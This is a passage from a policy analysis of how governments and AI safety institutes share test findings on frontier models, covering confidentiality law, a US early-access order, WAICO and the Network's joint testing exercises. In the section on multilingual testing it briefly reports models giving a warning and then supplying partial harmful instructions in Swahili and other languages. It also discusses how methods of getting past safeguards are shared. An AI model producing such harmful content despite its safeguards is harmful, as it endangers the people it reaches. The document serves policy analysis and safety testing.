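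Under the statute, a laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtained from its partner, such as a developer's description of its safeguards. It may also protect information that the joint work produced for up to five years, if that information would have counted as confidential had it come from the company. The transcript of a test probably falls under this second rule, at least in part, because CAISI's own work produced it. The laboratory can choose not to apply this protection, so a company that wants certainty has to put it into its contract.

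Britain's contracts with developers are harder to assess because their terms are not public. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that it "maintains long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", ITPro reported. The government sometimes declines to name the models as well. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as Google had provided Gemini 3. The minister answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

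There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy, since a company may not want competitors to know that a new model is nearly ready. But general terms, such as a standard clause on which governments may see results, would reveal nothing about any particular model, and publishing them would let allies know what they could ask for.

### The EU's rule on confidentiality

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the act to protect the confidential information they obtain. The duty covers trade secrets, source code, national security interests and classified information, among other things. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it.

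The same article also covers information about general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. So if the AI Office obtains a developer's safety documents, it cannot simply share them with the rest of the Network "as appropriate".

The last paragraph of Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with the other country that guarantees an adequate level of protection. Neither the Network's mission statement nor the published American technology deals contain such a guarantee.

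The words "regulatory authorities" may also exclude CAISI and the AI Security Institute, which test models but do not regulate AI companies. A cautious Commission lawyer might conclude that Article 78 does not allow the AI Office to send them confidential material, even under a confidentiality arrangement. A more generous reading is possible because an earlier paragraph preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The Commission could remove the doubt by naming the bodies it considers eligible. Otherwise, it can ask the company for consent, since a company may agree to the disclosure of its own secrets.

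On 1 June 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had also reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The AI Office's enforcement powers had not yet begun, so the Commission was still negotiating for access, much as the UK government does. Article 78 would probably cover what the Commission learns this way, provided it is applying the AI Act when it uses the model.

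### The American first look

The next day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directing several agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the US government early access to the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process to measure their hacking abilities.

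Under the order, a developer that takes part gives the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". PPC Land describes this as a review before public release, which is later than the order's wording indicates, because companies often let selected partners use a powerful model for weeks before the public can. If the UK government counts as one of those partners, it has to wait until the US period is over and can then test the model in the time left before the public launch. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also describes the order as giving the US government an exclusive preview.

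The order deals with company secrets more directly than the agreements between governments do. It makes access subject to suitable requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves their content to the framework. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law.

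The order has no provision on foreign governments. Developers and the US government are to choose the trusted partners together, and the order neither includes nor excludes a body such as the AI Security Institute. The framework might settle whether such a body qualifies. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank, a critic of the administration, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, citing in part the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on two Anthropic models ten days after the order.

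The White House's September request to keep new models from the British showed how the system could work in practice. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the offices that the order involves in designing the framework. Mint reported that a senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". De Zoete, however, said his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which would be consistent with that policy if the Americans tested it first.

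NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that after the administration dropped the request, Narayan, the British AI minister, said his confidence about future access came from "the conversations we've had". He did not point to a signed commitment. The British lost and regained access within weeks, and neither the 2024 memorandum nor the technology deal gave them grounds to object.

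### What CAISI could tell London, Tokyo and Brussels

Suppose an American company gives CAISI an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. CAISI finds that the model can take over the computer network of a typical hospital. British, Japanese and EU officials ask CAISI what it has learned.

CAISI can most easily share its method. It owns the tests that its staff wrote, and it can describe them to all three without the company's consent, as long as the description reveals nothing about the model. If the test came from the classified process in the June order, officials with authority over the classified material would have to approve sharing even the description.

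The finding is harder to share because CAISI learned it by using a model that the company supplied in confidence. CAISI should therefore assume that it needs the company's consent, unless the contract already gives that consent. The transcripts need the same consent and more protection, because an attacker could learn from them what to do. A description of the company's safeguards is the company's own secret, and a federal official who discloses such information without legal authority may be committing a crime under the Trade Secrets Act.

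Britain has the best chance of getting a full answer. The company could give Britain's AI Security Institute its own access, so that the two institutes could compare results without CAISI handing over the company's material. They did this in 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Today the company would probably also want to know that the White House did not object. If the findings were classified, US security officials would have to clear them for release to Britain, and the two governments could share them through their intelligence channels. CAISI would still need to state in writing whether Britain may pass the information to Canada, since no published term between the two institutes covers this.

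The Japanese institute would also need the company's consent, and probably the White House's approval, to receive test results. The technology deal does not entitle the institute to those results or oblige it to keep them secret. CAISI could require secrecy through a short written undertaking that names the people who may read the report and forbids them to pass it on without permission. It could use the nuclear regulators' wording almost unchanged.

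The company would probably be most reluctant to share the finding with the EU's AI Office, because the Office can fine it. Article 78 would stop the Commission from publishing the company's secrets, but it would not obviously stop the Commission from using the report to open an investigation. The company might agree to share the finding only if the AI Office promised not to use it for enforcement, and a regulator may be unable to promise that. The AI Office can also demand information from the company, but this power applies mainly to models on the EU market, so the Office might have to wait until the company released the model there.

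CAISI would still have some options if the company refused. If the model broke in through an unknown flaw in common hospital software, CAISI could report the flaw to the software's maker without naming the model or describing how the model found it. The June order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate such repairs with industry. Hospitals in Osaka and Lyon could then install the same fix as hospitals in Ohio, even if the Japanese and French governments never learned which model had found the flaw.

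## The case for sharing safety findings widely

People who favour wide sharing think most AI safety work is like a software fix, which works equally well in any country and costs almost nothing to copy once someone has written it. If researchers in one country find a way to stop a model from helping someone make a virus, developers everywhere can adopt it. That lowers the risk for everyone, including people in countries that did not help fund the research.

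Supporters also argue that sharing findings is fairer. Most countries have no company that builds leading AI models, yet their hospitals and banks face the same attacks as everyone else's. Even Germany could not test Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, and Kenya, a Network member, probably has less influence over American companies than Germany does. Supporters conclude that whoever can test a model should publish the findings unless there is a specific reason not to.

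### Is AI safety a global public good?

Supporters often call AI safety a "global public good", a term from economics. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, tests that description without recommending particular policies. Their 14 co-authors include researchers at Oxford, Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

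A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop others from benefiting. A stable climate is both. Fish in the open ocean are non-excludable but rival, because any fleet can catch them but a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the rest. Economists call academic journals a club good, because any number of people can read an article without using it up, but the publisher can shut out those who don't pay.

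A low risk of an AI disaster is a public good, since no country could keep that benefit to itself. Resources that researchers need to reduce the risk, such as computing power, money and specialists, are not public goods, because using them in one place makes them unavailable elsewhere, as when a specialist spends the year in London and so cannot work in Nairobi.

Safety findings are non-rival, but their owner can exclude people from them until someone publishes them. If CAISI shares a finding only with the AI Security Institute, the finding is a club good, like an article behind a paywall. Findings become public goods only after publication, so calling them public goods does not by itself show that governments ought to publish them. Test questions fit the definition of a public good even less well, because publishing them makes them less useful.

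The idea of a public good is more useful for explaining why there is too little safety research. A company that develops a better safeguard pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Governments are similarly tempted to let others pay. Blomquist and colleagues point out that this supports public funding, and that some states may gain enough from the work to pay for it whatever the others do. Britain is a plausible example, because it tests models mainly for its own security and publishing a summary afterwards adds little to the cost.

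The same paper warns that treating safety as a shared responsibility could leave the leading developers and their governments with too little of it. Nuclear and aviation safety began with national rules for particular operators and became international later. A country that relied on the international community to make AI safe might neglect to regulate the companies within its own jurisdiction.

### What countries without AI companies could receive

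For these countries, benefit sharing could include testing tools, training, computing time, early warnings and a say in what institutes test. Some of these cost much more than others.

Tools are the easiest to share, and Inspect, the British testing software, is already free. But a ministry needs people who can run the software and interpret the results, and most of them work at a few institutions. Training is therefore probably worth more to most countries than another toolkit. Computing time costs money with each use, so a donor has to decide how much to give and to whom.

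An early warning takes almost no effort to send, but the institute that made the discovery may need the developer's permission to share it because it may have promised secrecy. Giving other countries a say in what institutes test would also take little effort, though testers have limited time. Kenyan officials, for example, might care more about whether a chatbot's safeguards work in Swahili than about the next test on an American agency's list.

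None of this would entitle Kenya to a share of Anthropic's profits or a copy of its model. Officials could learn that a model can break into a certain kind of payment system and still not have the means to do it themselves. Companies have far more reason to refuse a request for the model than one for a warning, so asking for both together would make each harder to get.

The distinction is less clear for models that are good at hacking. The safety benefit to members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing came from Mythos's ability to find flaws. As a compromise, an institute that has the model could scan Kenya's payment software and send back a list of flaws.

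### China's version

China's government also argues for wide sharing, including of the models themselves. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for developing AI as a global public good under the United Nations, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By November it had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). No G7 country or EU member state had joined when The Business Times published *Waico* that autumn. Of the 37 members that SESEC listed in August, only Kenya also belongs to the Network.

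Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sets out WAICO's main terms. It deals only with civilian AI, and its purposes include making AI technologies and services more accessible and addressing AI risks together. It is to match members that need something with members that can supply it, help members build their own AI skills, coordinate technical standards, share best practices and encourage joint work on open-source AI.

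These are aims, so a member would find it hard to claim anything specific under them. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) gives the organisation's guiding vision as "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", which is about as vague as "mutual benefit" in the 1979 US-China agreement. Magliveras discusses nine of the articles, including those on purposes, voting, money and membership, and mentions no clause on who owns joint results, who may use a particular model or how members protect one another's secrets. A Kenyan ministry that wanted a Chinese institute's test results would probably have to negotiate for them separately, as it would with CAISI.

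The council, WAICO's decision-making body, could still write such rules. It decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and two members would then make a quorum. China's legislature ratified it first, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. The Russian government accepted it later that month, according to Vesti, a Russian state news site. A few early members could therefore settle the rules before most others can vote.

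Some WAICO members want much more than safety findings. At the organization's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars in a speech reported in InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI, and national security is the reason the United States usually gives for restricting access.

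So far, other countries have gained more from China's open-weight models than from WAICO. Anyone can download DeepSeek's V4-Pro and test it for any danger without asking the company or Beijing. No agreement between AI safety institutes allows this for a closed American model. At WAICO's launch, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called open source an important route to wider access to AI, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026). Rich countries use these models too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's government helped to fund, is built on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

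Open weights are a poor substitute for open findings, however, because they give everyone the model's capabilities without revealing what its developer learned about its dangers. Trivium China, an advisory firm, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open releases. It also thinks Beijing's conduct over COVID-19 suggests it would withhold information about what had happened. Other countries would most need a warning at that point. China's standards body has also begun drafting rules on how companies release open models and how others reuse them, so future models may come with more conditions.

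### The comparison with virus samples

Public health officials have spent years on a similar problem. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples from the World Health Organization (WHO), complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted in May 2025, is meant to settle such disputes in advance. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

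During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to provide WHO with 20% of their output as they produce it. Under legally binding contracts, they would donate at least 10% of output and sell WHO the rest of its share at affordable prices, according to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*. For example, a factory making a million doses a week would aim to set aside 200,000 for WHO, at least 100,000 of them free.

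This exchange has not started. The member states left the details to an annex, and the agreement opens for signature only once they have adopted that annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). The annex was due in May 2026, but in September governments were still negotiating over which pathogens to cover and what a country must do when it detects one (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After talks that ended on 13 November, they said they would finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). They have scheduled three more rounds, in January, February and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*).

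The comparison with AI works best when a country without AI companies discovers something that a developer needs. If Kenyan testers found that a chatbot refused English requests for nerve agent instructions but answered the same requests in Swahili, the developer would need the testers' prompts to repair the safeguard, just as a vaccine maker needs a virus sample. Kenya could reasonably ask for something in return, such as computing time or early access to the next model for its testers.

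African governments have proposed terms that Kenya could adapt. Under their plan, countries or regions would keep control of pathogen materials and data. A manufacturer would have to sign an access agreement with the country or a regional hub and a benefit-sharing agreement with WHO, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries in the same talks, said they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic. The same objection could be made to Xi's offer of 5,000 training places, which China could withdraw.

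But Kenya would rarely be in such a strong position. A new virus can appear anywhere, so poor countries often have the first samples, but the leading AI models come from a few countries, mainly the United States and China. Kenya would usually be asking for access with little to offer in exchange.

Quotas also make less sense for findings than for vaccines, because Berlin and Nairobi can read the same report but can't use the same dose. A fixed share might work for computing time, which is limited. The WHO's talks have moved slowly for a field like AI, in which Chinese developers alone release capable new models every few months.

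This kind of bargain also conflicts with publication by default. Kenya can demand something in return for its Swahili prompts only while it can withhold them. If it publishes them immediately, every developer can use them for free. Supporters of wide sharing therefore need to fund the benefits another way, most obviously with public money, or let countries without AI companies withhold some findings as leverage.

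### Misuse and payment

Anyone who publishes a finding gives up control over who reads it. A paper on how to get round a safeguard helps the developer repair it, but also helps criminals who read it first. Some tests contain dangerous instructions, and some safety methods also make models more capable. Publication also does little to reward whoever paid for the work. If British taxpayers fund a testing method and American companies use it for free, a future British government may spend less on such research.

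Supporters reply that most safety research is already public. Blomquist and colleagues say that free preprints and open-source software have historically been the norm in the field, but they give no figure for the share of research that is published. The reply is persuasive for university research but much weaker for attack transcripts and companies' internal studies. Owners often withheld this material because it seemed risky or valuable, so what others have published is little evidence of whether it would be safe to release.

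The problem of payment is easier to solve. Governments already fund weather forecasts and basic science and give much of the output away. The AI Security Institute and its partners fund outside safety research in the same way through the Alignment Project. Charging for a safeguard could defeat its purpose. If Britain sold licences for a method of blocking requests for help making biological weapons, some developers would do without it, and their models would still endanger people in Britain.

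The risk of misuse calls for exceptions to sharing findings widely by default. Testers could tell a developer about a weakness privately, wait for a repair and then publish, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. This works for a closed model, because its owner can repair the only version people use, but it works badly for open-weight models, because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. A published method of bypassing V4-Pro's safeguards would work on those copies indefinitely, so publishing weaknesses can be more dangerous when a company releases its models more openly.

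## The case for sharing in tiers among trusted partners

Governments that keep dangerous findings from the public still have to decide who else may see them. Supporters of tiered sharing would base that decision on the finding and the recipient.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Lara Thurnherr worked out a scheme of this kind for the British and American institutes, which have the closest contact with leading AI companies. The scheme covers what they should share with the rest of the Network.

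### Two questions about each item

Officials first check that sharing an item would have some benefit, such as building trust between governments, helping smaller institutes do more, or moving members closer to agreement about risks. Agreement would spare companies conflicting demands and leave developers fewer places where they could avoid safety rules.

If the item passes, officials ask whether it includes sensitive or proprietary information and whether a leak could advance research into more capable AI or harm national security.

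Each answer can be yes, no or unclear. If both are no, the institutes share the item with the whole Network by default. If either is yes, they withhold it from the Network for now, although they might still share it bilaterally with a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, officials decide case by case, according to national priorities.

Testing software such as Inspect does not need restricted access. The UK AI Security Institute wrote it, it contains no company secrets, and anyone can already download it.

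Detailed evaluation methods are harder to classify. An institute usually owns its methods, so the answer to the first question is often no. But a full method may include the tasks and the elicitation techniques that draw out a dangerous ability. Thurnherr rates the risk of a leak as unclear, which puts methods in the case-by-case tier. That seems generous, because Thurnherr also warns that leaked methods could help malicious actors, and a yes to the question about leaks would put methods in the withheld tier. The category is probably too broad. A method for testing school maths should not get the same answer as one for extracting an anthrax recipe, and Thurnherr agrees that narrower categories would leave fewer items unclear.

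Test results that the institute shares after a model's release are in the case-by-case tier, even if it did the testing before release. Results shared before release are in the withheld tier, along with access to unreleased models, model weights and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

### Why the release date matters

A result can become less sensitive once the model is released, even if its numbers stay the same. Suppose British testers find in May that a model due out in June is twice as good at hacking as its predecessor. In May, a rival company could learn from this that a strong new model is close, and a hostile government might learn which lines of research are worth copying. By July, anyone can open an account and test the model, so the finding reveals much less. The answer to the question about proprietary information has then changed from yes to unclear, and it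 may not become a clear no, because the full report could still contain details that the company supplied in confidence.

However, the release date is a poor guide to the risk of misuse. A leaked method of bypassing a model's safeguards is of little use to criminals before release, because they can't use the model yet, but after release they can try the method the day it leaks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body of leading AI developers, instead proposes that testers could share a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. An institute could reasonably apply both rules, using the release date for commercially sensitive results and the repair date for weaknesses.

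In 2024 the British and American institutes roughly followed Thurnherr's timetable when they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests" and gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October. By 19 November they had published results, but only the American ones for biology. On 20 November the whole Network met in San Francisco to discuss a joint test of a model that anyone could download.

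### Keeping the companies' cooperation

The best reason to accept these restrictions, given by Adan and her co-authors, is that companies may be less willing to let institutes test their models if other governments get the results. In their 2024 agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the US institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Thurnherr points out that an institute without legal powers could not force a reluctant company to share, and might not know what to ask for.

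Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each of nine partners had a 2% chance of leaking a report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17%. The company might never find out which partner was responsible, and would probably blame the institute that shared the report.

This argument is convincing for an institute that relies on goodwill, but weaker for the EU's AI Office, which can demand information by law. Thurnherr accepts that the case for protecting the relationship would also weaken if the British and American institutes gained the power to compel disclosure.

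Companies may also be more willing to share than officials fear. The Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers for information from tests of biological risk. The public would normally learn the research question, the general method and the main findings. Trusted networks, which could include government agencies and other AI developers, would get detailed methods and analysis. Training data, private datasets and weaknesses in a particular model would go only to those who need them, such as the model's developer or national security officials. The Forum's members therefore seem willing, in principle, to share detailed methods with a group that could include their competitors. But a company that would share its own methods might still object if an institute shared them without asking.

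Under the Forum's scheme, the tier can also depend on what the test finds. Some experts favour more openness when evaluators conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim and attackers can do less with the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish only general information, such as an overall risk level.

Publishing at least the risk level seems wise. If an institute sent its partners only reassuring reports, the partners would soon guess what a missing report meant but have no details to help them prepare.

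### Who has to wait

The obvious objection to tiers is that countries outside the trusted group get the least information, even when they need it most. Suppose American testers find that an unreleased model can break into the mobile payment system that many Kenyan shops use. Under Thurnherr's scheme, the result would stay out of the Network until the model's release, so Kenya would learn of the threat no earlier than attackers got the model. Kenya's access would depend on how much the US government trusts it, even though its need for a warning depends on what its shops use.

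Supporters can reply that a government could share less detail instead of waiting. Thurnherr suggests this for cyber incidents at AI companies, where a vague report might be safe to share even if the full one is not. American officials could tell Kenya's central bank which software to repair. That would remove much of the harm, but only if the Americans realised that the finding mattered to Kenya, because Kenyan officials could not ask for a report they didn't know existed.

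Thurnherr also assumes that Britain and the United States hold the valuable information, and admits that they may lose this advantage. Britain's position already looks less secure than it did in 2024. The White House's request to American companies in September 2026 made Britain an outsider for several weeks. Anyone can also test Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so no government controls all the results.

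Tiers based on trust can therefore change quickly. They also tend to favour old allies. Britain and Australia, for example, have a memorandum under which they plan to share insights on AI capabilities. Britain's AI minister described it as an agreement between "trusted partners", according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. A new institute in a country without such ties would have to earn access some other way, perhaps by contributing useful tests.

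### What the Network has tested together

The Network's members have run three joint testing exercises. Most of what they exchanged belongs in Thurnherr's lowest-risk tier or is close to it.

| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Tests | What members exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B (open) | Three public benchmarks | Code, output logs, test settings |
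| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (open) | Public benchmarks and one internal French benchmark | Translations, human gradings, the French test |
| July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, UK for hacking | One closed and one open model for fraud and leaks; two open models for hacking | Mostly public benchmarks, plus ten Kenyan tasks | Translated tasks and tools, human gradings, analysis |

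The first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that three institutes gave the model the same school maths problems, with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The American institute scored it at 96.4% and the British institute at 94.8%, but Singapore's institute scored it at 89.9%.

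The institutes exchanged code and output logs to find out why their scores differed. Their software had parsed the model's answers differently, and the institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

If Singapore had run the test alone and shared only its score, the other members would have had little reason to doubt it. Thurnherr warns against eliminating all duplicate work for a similar reason, since several institutes should check some results. The episode also shows a weakness in tiers that give partners only headline results, because the members needed the code and logs to find the mistake. Sharing these is harmless for a school maths test, but the logs of a test on nerve agents might contain the material an institute wants to withhold. Its partners would then receive a score they could not check.

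On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 when the Americans ran it, 77.5 when Singapore did and 73.3 when Britain did. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their prompts. A partner who receives a score therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried to raise it.

In the second exercise, members compared how well two models' safeguards worked in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but both models stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of their English results. The models were worst at resisting attempts to bypass their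 safeguards.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that in Swahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied partial or suggestive harmful instructions anyway. Native speakers also caught mistakes by the AI model that graded the answers, particularly in Telugu and Farsi. Kenya, where Swahili is widely spoken, could therefore have useful findings to offer in a tiered system.

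Members were cautious even with this material. Vij and colleagues did not reveal which of the two models got which scores, although both models and the test prompts were public.

The hacking part of the second exercise included the most sensitive exchange that members have described. France supplied an internal benchmark of 13,000 prompts, and the British institute ran each of them ten times on Mistral Large. Under Thurnherr's scheme, an internal benchmark counts as a detailed evaluation method, which officials should consider sharing case by case. France evidently trusted Britain with the benchmark, and using an open-weight model also helped because the testers did not have to show its developer the questions.

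The third exercise covered agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. In one kind of task, an agent had to post tweets from a file and could pass by leaving out the one tweet that contained sensitive information, such as a password. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger, closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across nine languages, and the smaller, open model about 23%.

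Those rates do not imply harm in all the other cases, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. The grading was also uncertain. The two AI models that served as judges disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient.

For the hacking tests, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on public sets of exercises. Raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) barely improved one model's success on the harder set. This may not apply to newer models, since the Network's 2026 guide cites later British work in which higher limits did raise success rates on hacking tasks.

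The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the hacking tests used software from its institute. Singapore ran the fraud and data leak tests, for which Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks. At least for this kind of testing, useful information comes from many members, including some without leading AI companies.

But the three exercises barely tested the difficult terms. Members did not need a company's permission to download an open model, and a public benchmark has no secret questions to protect. Even the closed model did not require governments to exchange weights. The exercises are good evidence that members can work together technically, but little evidence that ten governments could protect a company's confidential results, since members did not report sharing any.

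Some members have continued to work in pairs. In June 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) reported a joint test of whether agents leak data in 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding. Two institutes can agree on terms more easily than ten, so pairs may be a good way to try out more sensitive work.

### The 2026 guidance

The Network's February 2026 consensus is that evaluators should explain their methods and choices, estimate the uncertainty in their results, describe each test separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Members did not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. They also left open what to withhold, although the AI Security Institute noted that openness and safety probably conflict less for harmless abilities, such as those that public benchmarks measure.

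Members of the Network wanted common methods for different reasons. The American institute's aims include promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Those aims fit sharing among allies better than open publication.

*Best Practice*, the July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more practical instructions. Evaluators should keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, code and settings. They should also record whether safeguards were on and how they tried to get round them. The three institutes used records like these to find the mistake in Singapore's maths score. An institute that keeps such records doesn't have to share them, but it will still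 have them if it decides to share them later.

The guide covers only automated tests that someone else has already designed. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It therefore would not cover the British test in which Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network. Its guidance on secrecy repeats the usual advice about keeping test questions out of training data.

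In a post that accompanied the guide, the Canadian AI Safety Institute says an evaluator who can't release a dangerous set of questions should still explain how experts created and checked it, and perhaps provide made-up examples. The evaluator should also give a margin of error. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a second model's 87% does not prove that it is better. With this information, a partner can partly judge a result without seeing the questions.

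The Canadian institute and the companies disagree about sharing methods of getting past a model's safeguards. The institute suggests that evaluators could send these methods securely to the model's developer or to government bodies such as the Network's members. The Frontier Model Forum would normally make even trusted networks wait until the developer has repaired the model. The Forum's rule is safer if the repair is quick, but if it takes months, other governments may need the information to protect their own systems. The Network plans to write guidance on agents next, so its members will have to decide how much detail about a successful attack to give one another.

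## The case for narrow cooperation between rivals

Tiered sharing depends on trust, and the United States and China have little of it. Some researchers argue that the two countries can still cooperate on a few safety problems where a partner acting in bad faith could do little damage. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, try to identify those problems. The paper's 22 authors include Lara Thurnherr, who devised the tiered scheme for the British and American institutes, and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. None of them lists a Chinese institution, so the paper probably reflects Western concerns better than Chinese ones.

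Rivals have several reasons to cooperate on sensitive technology. Some dangers cross borders, which is why the United States and China agreed to act jointly against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Rivals may also want to avoid alarming each other. The Open Skies Treaty, which the United States and Russia have since left, let its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. The planes' sensors had a fixed resolution, so each government knew how much the others could see. Sometimes one country is also safer because its rival's technology is less likely to go wrong.

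### Locks for Soviet weapons

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States gained from better locks on Soviet weapons even if it received nothing in return.

Bucknall and colleagues, who take the case from work by Jeffrey Ding, give two reasons why this was possible. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing anything sensitive about their weapons.

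The second condition is harder to meet with AI. A bomb's lock is a separate part, so its designers can describe it without describing the bomb. Many AI safeguards are part of the model itself, which the developer has trained to refuse certain requests. To explain why that training works, the developer might have to describe the model, the data and earlier attempts that failed.

Safeguards outside the model are closer to the nuclear locks. An American company could tell a Chinese one that it requires two employees to approve any copying of model weights, or describe a switch that cuts an AI agent off from the internet, without revealing how its models work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing techniques that reliably stop a system from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided the techniques lower the risk for everyone and reveal no commercial or military secrets.

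A gift of this kind also needs no inspections, because the United States would have been no worse off if the Soviet Union had ignored the design. An agreement in which each side gives something up, such as a limit on training larger models, does need them, because a side that keeps its promise loses if the other cheats.

### The four risks

Bucknall and colleagues list four ways in which joint safety research could backfire on a government:

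1. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere. A country that wanted to be the only one with a new capability would lose that advantage, and some work might be too dangerous to do even alone.
2. It could advance the rival's capabilities more. The rival might apply the results better, or learn from the experts and computers that the project gave it access to.
3. It could expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. To estimate what an AI-run cyberattack could do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
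4. It could give the rival openings to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

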